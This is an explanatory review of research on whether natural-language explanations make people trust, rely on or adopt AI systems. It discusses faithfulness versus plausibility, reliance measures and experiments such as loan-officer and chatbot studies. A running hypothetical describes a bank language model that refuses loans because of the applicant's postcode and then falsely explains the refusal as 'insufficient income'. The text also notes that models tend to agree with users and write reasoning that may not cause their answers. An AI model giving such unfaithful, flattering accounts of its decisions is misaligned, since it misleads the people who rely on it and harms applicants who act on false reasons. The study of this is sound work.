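# Whether natural-language explanations determine acceptance of AI systems

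## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Most modern AI systems learn from data, and what they learn is stored as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. A doctor or loan officer who receives a recommendation from such a system sees the result but not the reasons for it. Many researchers, companies and public bodies have concluded that people will not accept these systems until they can give reasons, preferably in ordinary sentences.

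The idea is older than today's systems. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could already list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) traces the link between explanation and trust to developers who wanted people to adopt their algorithms, and calls it "a habit more than best-practice". *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, starts from the premise that people will not use a model or prediction they do not trust. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), a study of symptom-checker apps, states that explanations are necessary for users to adopt AI. In September 2026 the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, in *Бизнесът налива милиарди в изкуствен интелект*, reported that, according to a survey by SAS, a company that sells AI software, employees reject even correct recommendations if the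 system cannot explain them. *What explainable AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, says, for example, that a system that refuses someone a loan must explain its reasoning so that people can be sure the decision is not biased.

A refused loan also shows what can go wrong with the idea. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend approval or refusal to a loan officer. The model has learned from old lending records to refuse people from certain postcodes, whatever else is in their applications. It recommends refusing a woman from one of these postcodes who has a modest salary, and it would have done the same if she earned twice as much. When the officer asks why, the model writes "insufficient income". The officer finds this reasonable, since her salary is modest and banks often refuse people on that ground.

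### Four kinds of acceptance

A report that the explanation made people accept the bank's model could mean four things. The officer or the applicant might rate the model higher on a questionnaire, which is stated trust. The officer might follow the model's recommendation and refuse the loan, which is reliance and concerns one piece of advice at a time. The bank might start using the model regularly in all its branches, which is adoption. Or a regulator might allow the bank to use it, which is legal permission and does not depend on whether anyone at the bank likes the model.

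*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* makes the usual argument that explanations raise trust and the propensity to rely on a system, and that people are less likely to adopt a system they do not trust. It adds that European data protection law requires information about the logic of a decision. The links between explanation, trust and adoption are weaker than they look. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and they treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A person may trust a system merely because it agrees with her, and may rely on a system she distrusts because her job requires it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that measuring the attitude to draw conclusions about the behaviour, or the reverse, risks confusion.

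Studies have found that people's opinions of a system or its explanations do not always match how often they follow its advice. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants in a loan approval simulation rated their trust at 2.98 on average without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. The ratings do not show whether participants followed the advice more often. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations, and those who found the system more explainable also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.71), but explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted its recommendations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), by contrast, participants reported equal trust in two versions of a highly accurate classifier but more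 often followed the version whose explanations were more truthful.

### What "determine" would require

To show that explanations determine acceptance, a researcher has to change the explanation, keep everything else the same and find that acceptance changes. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment of this kind on stated trust, run by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court ruling that a judge had reached with the help of AI, and gave only some of them an explanation. Confidence in the reliability of the process was 4.22 on a seven-point scale with an explanation and 2.82 without one. The difference is considerable, but 4.22 is barely above the midpoint and the ruling was hypothetical.

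Even a clean comparison of this kind can mislead, because people may respond to the appearance of a reason rather than to the reason itself. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* draws on older work about "placebic" explanations, which raise trust whatever their content. At the bank, "refused because the application did not meet the criteria for approval" might reassure the officer as much as "insufficient income" does. A stricter experiment would compare a real reason with an empty one of the same length.

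The effect of explanations must also be large compared with other influences. The bank might adopt the model because it is accurate, because it halves the cost of handling an application, or because the head of credit at another branch recommends it. If such factors decide nearly every case, explanations have some influence but determine very little. Accuracy can outweigh explanations. In the 2019 classifier study, participants did not trust a classifier that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation came with it. The "only if" form of the claim is stronger still, and one widely used system that gives no reasons would refute it as far as adoption is concerned.

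An explanation that works does not necessarily raise acceptance. XAI researchers use the term "explainability-trust hypothesis" for the expectation that it will, and *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reports mixed results from experiments testing it. One possible reason is that an explanation can expose a fault. If the bank's model had written "wrong postcode", a conscientious officer would rightly have trusted it less. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) also questions whether explanation comes before trust, arguing that people may need to trust a system because explaining it is so difficult.

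### Three ways to explain the same refusal

A natural-language explanation gives the reason for an output in ordinary sentences. Much of the research on AI explanations has tested other kinds, so its results do not necessarily apply to natural-language ones.

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. LIME alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results around the case in question. The simple model's weights are the scores. For the refused applicant, changing the postcode would change the recommendation and changing the salary would not, so the postcode would receive nearly the whole score and the officer would see a bar chart with one long bar. SHAP, another common method, averages how much the output changes when an input is added to each possible combination of the others. These scores come from the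 AI system's behaviour, but they are approximations.

A bank could also use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a scorecard that awards points for salary, years in work and postcode and refuses anyone below a threshold. The officer can add up the points herself, so she needs no separate explanation. Not every model called readable can be checked this way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verifying. Researchers had described attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight different pieces of its input, as inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on that claim.

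Developers can combine these forms, for instance by having a language model turn attribution scores into sentences. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) favour this use of language models for readers without technical training, but warn that the rewriting can leave things out or invent causes.

### How a language model comes to explain itself

A self-explanation is a natural-language explanation that a model writes about its own output, such as "insufficient income". Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then selects one and adds it to the text. When the bank's model reads the application, the postcode drives this calculation and the model produces "refuse". The officer's question is then added to the text, and the model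 generates its answer in the same way. "Insufficient income" is a likely answer because refused loans and low incomes often occur together in the human writing from which the model learned. No step in this procedure compares that answer with whatever drove the refusal.

Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that the same process makes the prediction and writes the explanation, and that it has no access to information about its own workings. Developers also train models to give coherent, helpful replies that readers like, and these models tend to agree with their users, so an explanation easily matches what the reader already believed. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the demand for user-friendly interfaces makes explanations more convincing, but perhaps less accurate.

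Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. The answer continues from this text, so the trace can affect it, but the postcode may still influence both the trace and the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments with planted cues that the reasoning a model writes out is not always what causes its prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for reasons can change the decision itself. The officer would then receive reasons for a decision that the model might not have made if it had not been asked for them.

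Self-explanations still have some value. The model works from the same application when it answers and when it explains, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations help predict what models will do. But the process does not guarantee that an explanation is accurate, so researchers have to measure how often explanations are accurate.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can be either one without the other, as four possible explanations of the postcode refusal show.

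| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "The applicant lives in a postcode where the bank has rarely lent." | "Insufficient income." |
| Not plausible | "Tokens 41 to 43 moved the output below the threshold." (These tokens are the postcode, but the officer cannot tell.) | "The application arrived on a Tuesday." |

The officer would ignore the Tuesday sentence and question the one about tokens. "Insufficient income" gives the officer no reason to do either, and the applicant may spend a year finding better-paid work only for the model to refuse her again. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge reading a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), on a technique for putting a model's internal states into words, describes an extreme form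 of the opposite failure, a text that another program could use to recover the internal state but that no human could read.

Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may spot a flaw in a medical explanation that impresses a layperson, and an officer who can check the bank's income rules might catch the false reason. A faithful explanation can accurately report the basis of a bad decision, as the sentence about the bank's past lending does. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is. If salary had played a small part in the refusal, "insufficient income" would have been slightly faithful.

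Asking people whether an explanation seems accurate cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Investigators have to experiment on the model instead, for instance by raising only the applicant's salary, then changing only her postcode. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such tests as proxies, because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions. The results are harder to interpret for language models, since a missing comma may change an answer.

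### Following right advice and wrong advice

More reliance is an improvement only if the advice is good. Suppose the officer handles 100 applications, and the model's recommendation is right for 75 and wrong for 25. The invented figures below show what she might do without explanations and with two kinds of explanation.

| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
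|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 50 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 65 |

Accepting wrong advice is overreliance. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, means accepting right advice more often than wrong advice. Without explanations, the officer accepts 60 per cent of both right and wrong advice, so she does not discriminate. The persuasive explanation raises both rates to 80 per cent. She still does not discriminate, and she makes ten more correct decisions only because the model is usually right. Accepting every recommendation would have given her 75 correct decisions. With the explanation that exposes errors, she accepts 67 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice. She still accepts 60 recommendations in total, so a study that counted only acceptances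 would show no effect from this explanation.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* why the combined accuracy of a person and an AI system cannot show what went right or wrong in their interaction. In their experiment, 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from a system that drew on photographs and specifications. Natural-language explanations made the decisions more accurate, but Mishra and colleagues attribute the gain to participants following the advice more, whether or not it was correct.

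The common measures of reliance can hide this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two. Switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the system's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the system's answer. If an officer would have lent £10,000, reads a recommendation of £4,000 and settles on £7,000, the weight is 0.5, because the officer moved half the distance. Neither figure depends on whether the advice was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separately counts people who gave up a wrong first answer for right advice and people who gave up a right one for wrong advice. Recording the first answer also shows whether the advice persuaded an officer or the officer already agreed with it.

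Even if explanations helped users tell correct advice from incorrect advice, that would not prove the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject the advice that comes with it and make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model decided.

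### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys can show what loan officers and applicants say they trust, want and use. Experiments can show whether an explanation by itself changes stated trust, reliance or discrimination under conditions set by the researchers. Field trials can show whether that effect persists at a working bank, where real money is at stake and colleagues' opinions matter, and whether staff keep using the system. Tests on the model can show whether "insufficient income" is a faithful explanation of its decision, regardless of who believes it. Legal texts can show whether the bank must give reasons and whether those reasons must be accurate.

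## What people say they want, what they ask for and what they use

### Doctors and the first program that explained itself

The belief that professionals will demand reasons from a computer owes much to MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s. A doctor answered its prompts about a patient with a serious infection, and it worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules that its developers had written with the help of specialists. When prompted for a test result, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing "HOW" showed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were faithful because the program printed the same rules that it ran.

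MYCIN gave good explanations, but its developers never got it into clinical use. A consultation meant sitting at a terminal and typing answers to a long series of questions, which a busy doctor had little reason to do. The developers designed their next medical program, ONCOCIN, with the obstacles to MYCIN's use in mind. Good explanations were therefore not enough to get MYCIN adopted, though they may still have been necessary.

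Teach and Shortliffe (1981) then surveyed 146 doctors about what they wanted from a computer consultant, in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and the other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors. They rated 15 possible demands on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for eight of the 15.

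| Rank | The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| 2 | be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 4 | improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| 7 | simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| 13 | never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
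| 14 | never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| 15 | become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

These ratings do not support Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that doctors would reject a system that gave its advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. The survey did not measure how accurate a system had to be. Its only two items on accuracy were statements that a system must never err, and a doctor who knows that specialists make mistakes can disagree with those while still insisting on a system that is usually right. The doctors also did not have to give up anything to get an explanation, so they had no reason to hold back in asking for one.

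The questionnaire also asked about acceptance directly. On average the doctors approved of 5.5 out of eight uses of computers, which ranged from keeping medical records to replacing doctors in places that had too few. Speciality was the only characteristic that predicted their answers. Surgeons approved of 4.4 uses on average, and doctors in fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics approved of 6.0. Half of those who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, yet they approved of about as many uses as before. Across the whole sample, doctors who demanded more also tended to approve of slightly more uses, so strong demands were not a sign of reluctance.

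Teach and Shortliffe themselves offered another account of why doctors adopt some technologies and resist others. CT scanning had succeeded, they argued, because it gave doctors faster and more reliable information and left them to manage the patient. A CT scanner doesn't explain its images in words. Automated history-taking systems were also accurate and reliable, but doctors resisted them, perhaps because the systems took over part of a doctor's job. On this account, acceptance depends on whether a machine assists or replaces the professional, and explanations matter mainly because they make a program seem more like a consulting colleague.

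They advised developers that a system should justify itself in "understandable and persuasive" terms, which is a description of a plausible explanation. In 1981 nobody had much reason to ask for faithfulness separately, because a program like MYCIN explained itself by printing its own rules. A language model's self-explanation has no such connection to its output, so a survey that finds people want explanations no longer shows whether they want plausible ones or faithful ones.

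### Making people choose between accuracy and reasons

The Stanford doctors could ask for everything they wanted without giving anything up. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) first let people do the same and then made them choose. They ran seven studies with 2,475 participants who were not AI experts. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for each of twenty AI applications, drawn from reports of AI already in use, to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The researchers defined an explainable AI as one whose decisions can be explained in non-technical terms, which comes close to requiring natural-language explanations.

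The median answer was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Answers did not differ significantly between AI that took the decision and AI that only recommended one to a human. Two further samples, chosen to represent the US and UK populations, gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. In both countries, high-stakes applications scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones.

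High-stakes applications differ from trivial ones in many other ways, so Nussberger and colleagues also wrote several versions of each story, such as one about an AI allocating vaccines. The versions differed only in how much was at stake and whether the resource was scarce. High stakes and scarcity each raised the ratings, and neither effect depended on the other.

Participants cared about explainability at all levels of accuracy. But when a more explainable system was less accurate, they put accuracy first. They did so under the same conditions, high stakes and scarcity, that had led them to rate explainability as important. These findings are compatible, because someone waiting for a scarce treatment wants both the right decision and the reason for it, and wants both more when she has more to lose. An importance rating measures how much she wants the reason, but doesn't show which she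 would choose if she could have only one.

None of the participants had to use any of these systems, and Nussberger and colleagues say that they studied attitudes, not choices. They also cite a behavioural experiment with a contrary result, in which people who saw an AI joke recommender as opaque avoided relying on it, although they knew it was more accurate than humans.

A quick rating may not reflect what people think after considering the matter. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two UK citizens' juries held in February 2019. The jurors, 18 in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain themselves even if that made their decisions less accurate. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to resemble the English population and paid them £500 each.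 The jurors heard expert witnesses, some of whom argued for one side, and discussed four situations in small groups. For each situation they voted on three systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B matched an expert and explained its decisions partly. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave almost no explanation.

| Situation | Votes for A (full explanation) | Votes for B (partial explanation) | Votes for C (most accurate) |
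|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The medical votes fit the findings of Nussberger and colleagues, since the stakes are high, donor kidneys are scarce, and jurors favored accuracy by a wide margin. But only 8 of 36 jurors chose the most accurate system for criminal justice, where a case can matter as much to a person as an operation, so high stakes alone cannot explain the preference for accuracy.

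The jurors' reasons suggest that explanation matters most to people who can act on it. On kidneys, one group wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". A patient with a stroke or a failing kidney mostly needs the right treatment, and knowing how the computer chose it would change little. Jurors who favoured explanation thought that people could learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and that humans could find and correct a system's biases. A rejected job applicant can use a reason to prepare a better application, and a defendant can use one to contest the decision. A false explanation also does the most harm to people in these positions, because they will act on it.

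These votes came from 36 people who had heard a week of expert evidence. In the recruitment case, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B, while the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, without claiming that real systems would perform that way. Nussberger and colleagues note that explainability only sometimes reduces accuracy.

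Language models have changed the choice. System C was accurate but gave no explanations, whereas an equally accurate language model would give reasons in good English whenever anyone asked. The jurors might well have preferred such a model to all three systems. But they did not have to decide how much accuracy they would give up to know that its reasons were true.

### Loan officers who preferred not to know

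Companies say much the same as the public. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, 85 per cent of businesses believe that transparency is critical to winning consumers' trust. The SAS survey that Standart reported had a stronger finding, that employees rejected correct recommendations that came without reasons. Both findings are based on what people said they or their customers would do.

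Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, observed what people did when an explanation was available. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers on real loans from a private US lender. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI system had classified as low risk and one as high risk. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), called for about 2,500 participants, who could approve $10,000 for both borrowers or for only one. The lender acted on a participant's response if the researchers drew it at random.

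One group of participants received a fixed bonus, and the other received a bonus only if the borrower repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, gives the amounts as $0.50 and $1.00. The only explanation available to some participants was a vague description of how a neural network predicts risk. Others could also see which financial details had counted against the high-risk borrower, according to SHAP, and a third version included the borrower's race and gender. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether people wanted to see feature attributions, and its results may not apply to explanations a chatbot writes.

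Participants were deciding on a real loan. When they had the choice, about 80 per cent chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanation of why it had rated one borrower lower.

Participants whose bonus depended on loan repayment were more likely than those on fixed pay to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. When the experiment drew attention to checking the system for unfairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the fixed-pay group to skip the explanation. To test whether they just disliked extra reading, Chan ran a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the difference between the two groups almost disappeared in that version.

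Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because a loan officer who learns that the system penalises women or non-White borrowers has to choose between a bonus and a clear conscience, while one who never looks can keep both. Participants who saw an explanation revealing such a penalty were indeed more likely to override the AI's recommendation. The people who stood to gain most from relying on the system were the keenest to avoid such explanations.

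In a further part of the experiment, participants could give up one cent to take a dollar from the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision. By Altiorem's account, the penalties were 51 per cent higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the AI. People may skip explanations when making their own decisions and still expect others to read them. Answers to surveys about whether AI should explain its decisions probably reflect this expectation of others to a large extent, since most respondents imagine being subject to those decisions.

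A second experiment found a reason for not wanting explanations that was unrelated to conscience. Participants had to predict whether a previous borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and an explanation would reveal whether that was the cause. Participants first stated how much they would pay for the explanation. A random price then determined whether they could buy it, so they gained nothing by misstating the amount. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

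This news should have made the explanation more valuable. The certificate showed that the AI's warning was mistaken if it was based on the gap, but gave participants no reason to disregard a warning based on something else. Only the explanation could show what the warning was based on. Yet the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 per cent. They seem to have felt that they now knew enough. When Chan guided participants through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7 per cent instead.

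So the 45 per cent is a poor measure of how useful explanations are. Some people avoided them because they would have been useful, and others failed to see their use. But the figure is evidence against the claim that people will not act on AI advice until they have a reason for it, at least when someone else bears most of the consequences, as here, where a participant could lose at most a dollar and the borrower could lose $10,000.

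### Asking a human adviser and asking an AI

*Explaining Away AI Insights*, from Smith School of Business, describes an experiment by Tracy Jenkin, Anton Ovchinnikov, Cecilia Ying and Stephanie Kelley. They asked 363 business students to imagine letting a property through an online service like Airbnb. The students learned that similar properties had rented for $110 to $170, then chose a price. An adviser, human for some students and AI for others, recommended a higher or lower price. Every recommendation would have increased their expected revenue. Before settling on a final price, the students could ask the adviser to explain.

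Only half of the participants asked for an explanation. They were less likely to ask the AI than the human, and somewhat more likely to do what the AI recommended. If AI advice needed more explaining than human advice, one would expect the opposite. Even those who asked often kept their original price.

The direction of the advice had a clearer effect. Students told to lower their price were significantly less likely to comply than students told to raise it, which the researchers attributed to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Many real hosts distrust Airbnb's own Smart Pricing tool, and practitioners said this is because owners overvalue what they own and so think the tool prices it too low. A host who rejects an unexplained price may therefore seem to need an explanation when she would have rejected any price below her own, explained or not.

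The researchers suggest that people consider an AI good with data but doubt that it can give an explanation they would understand. If they are right, students expected bad explanations and so did not ask for them, and might have asked more often if the system had explained itself well. Practitioners they interviewed beforehand said that AI explanations can be poor. The journal article on the study, *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, describes existing evidence as conflicting on whether people benefit from being able to ask an AI for an explanation.

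### How often chatbot users question an answer

Chatbots have largely removed this obstacle, since anyone can type "why?" and get a readable reply. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how often people question what a chatbot tells them, using two collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations collected with users' consent. Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message and kept the 368,644 pairs in which the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had responded to it.

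A language model then classified the users' messages as checking, challenging or accepting. Suppose a chatbot says that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday. A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging, and one who moves on to the next question is accepting. Users checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of these answers and accepted the other 71.3 per cent.

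Neither figure measures how often people ask for reasons. Challenging means disputing an answer, checking includes a simple "Are you sure?", and a user who asks how a procedure works without doubting the answer counts as accepting it. Users' behaviour after accepting an answer gives a better idea of the proportions. Their next message checked the new answer in 8.2 per cent of cases and challenged it in 10.1 per cent. So even among users who expressed doubt, many already had an answer of their own and wanted the chatbot to correct itself.

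The doubt was also very uneven. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, Biswas and Lin found that users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 71 per cent of answers or more. This group included 14.0 per cent of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2 per cent of those about writing. Users seeking technical help may object more often because they soon find out whether the advice works.

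Users often accepted answers that appealed to an authority but gave no link to a source. The researchers' software detected language invoking research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9 per cent of the answers, and a web address in 1.33 per cent. A manual check found that about a third of the detections of such language were mistaken. After correcting for this, about 16 answers appealed to an authority for every one that included a web address. Some links may have appeared on the screen without being saved in the record, so the true gap could be smaller. Users seldom asked the chatbot for sources.

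Visible reasoning had no consistent relationship with whether users challenged or accepted an answer. In ShareChat conversations, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.5 times as high after answers with a reasoning trace as after answers without one, controlling for topic, model and answer length. In WildChat, it was 0.86 times as high. The collections differ in their users and models, and the traces weren't randomly assigned, so these figures cannot show that a trace makes users more or less sceptical. But they give some reason to doubt that showing the reasoning reliably settles users' questions.

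Acceptance here means that a user carried on with the conversation. This is weaker than reliance, since the transcript does not show whether anyone acted on an answer, for example by submitting an application by the deadline. It is also hard to tell why a user raised no objection. A user who checked the deadline on the agency's website and found it correct would count as accepting, while one who gave up and closed the window would not be counted at all. When a human reviewer checked 200 messages that the model had labelled as accepting, 81 per cent fitted the description.

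### Growing use, hidden reasoning

ChatGPT's use has grown, whatever doubts users may have. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Between those dates, in September 2024, it released o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a summary of the model's reasoning while withholding the raw trace. Google and Anthropic switched to summaries for their leading models in 2025.

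This growth is strong evidence that the public will adopt AI systems without being able to verify their reasons. Hundreds of millions of people started using ChatGPT even though a user who reads a summary of a trace cannot compare it with the original, and even the original may not reveal what caused the answer. The figures do not rule out that hiding the traces slowed the growth, since the models also became more capable over the same period, which could have masked the effect.

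Explanations may still matter to these users. ChatGPT gives reasons for much of what it writes without being asked, and more on request, and they are usually fluent. Many of the 71.3 per cent of answers that users accepted in Biswas and Lin's data presumably already contained a reason good enough for the reader. People might have abandoned an equally accurate chatbot that never gave reasons. ChatGPT's growth does not rule this out, because everyone who uses it gets plausible explanations and there is no similar chatbot without them to compare it with.

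People use spam filters and photo-sorting software on their phones every day, though neither gives reasons in sentences. So the claim that people adopt AI only if it explains itself in words is false as a general statement. Its defenders could reply that they never had such software in mind, and the ratings Nussberger and colleagues collected would support them, since participants cared least about an explanation for organising pictures.

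Parole, at the other end of those ratings, is a harder case for both sides. Participants thought explanation extremely important there, yet the researchers had taken the example from AI already in use. A prisoner does not choose the system that helps decide his release and cannot switch to another if it gives no reasons. Its use is therefore evidence only of what the authorities were willing to accept.

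## Experiments with the general public

Unlike records of real conversations, such as those Biswas and Lin studied, experiments can show whether an explanation changes what people do. Researchers randomly choose which people see an explanation, or which questions come with one.

Most of these experiments follow the same design. The researchers recruit people online, often a few hundred, pay them a few dollars and give them between eight and twenty questions. For each question, a participant sees an AI system's answer, with or without an explanation, and accepts or rejects the answer. Some of the answers, often half, are wrong, so the researchers can measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

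These experiments usually measure reliance. They show whether an explanation is plausible enough to change what people do, but not whether it is faithful. In several experiments, the explanation could not have been faithful, because the researchers or a second AI system wrote it.

### Empty reasons

Psychologists were testing how people respond to explanations from strangers long before anyone tested explanations from language models. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone approach people who were about to use a university copying machine and ask to go first. The table shows the share who agreed.

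| Reason the stranger gave | Five pages to copy | Twenty pages to copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

In an experiment where people asked to go ahead of others at a copying machine, some gave the reason "because I have to make copies", which is empty because everyone who uses the machine has to make copies. It worked as well as a real reason when the favour was small and had no effect when the favour was large. Most experiments on AI advice resemble the small favour, since a participant who accepts a wrong answer loses a few cents or nothing.

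*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which users of an AI system were as satisfied with empty, or placebic, explanations as with ones they could act on. It also reports a strict test that used language models in place of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use would be. They always received the same kinds of data about the forecast, in some cases with an explanation of it and in others with an explanation of the forecast for a different week.

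The judges picked the right size of error in 45.0 per cent of cases without an explanation, 47.9 per cent with the right one and 45.8 per cent with the wrong one. These differences are not significant. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, though the increase with the wrong one narrowly missed significance. In another task, the researchers fed the forecasting model false figures for past consumption, and the judges had to notice that its forecast was unreliable. They did so in 30 per cent of cases without an explanation and in only 15 per cent with one, because the explanations made the false figures seem sensible.

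All 2,730 judgments came from language models, so these results are not evidence about the public, but they are a reason to run the same test on people. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be misled even more easily, but have not tested this.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment from before chatbots. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system explained its answers by highlighting words in the reviews and giving written rationales for the logic questions. Participants did better with the AI's help, but the explanations did not improve their performance further. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

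Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found much the same with text from a chatbot. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was correct half the time. Its answers came with an explanation about a paragraph long, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often they ended up with the correct answer.

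| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so a wrong answer from Theta often agreed with what a participant already thought. The 78 per cent figure therefore overstates how much a bare answer influenced participants.

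In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5, so participants accepted more errors but still did slightly better overall. However, the researchers report no significant difference between the two increases, and participants showed no sign of distinguishing good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the AI system, Theta, justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The researchers had generated both kinds of explanation by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, for the same question, why the wrong answer was correct.

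Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask questions. When Theta's answer was wrong, they wanted to ask something further in 65 per cent of cases without an explanation and 28 per cent with one.

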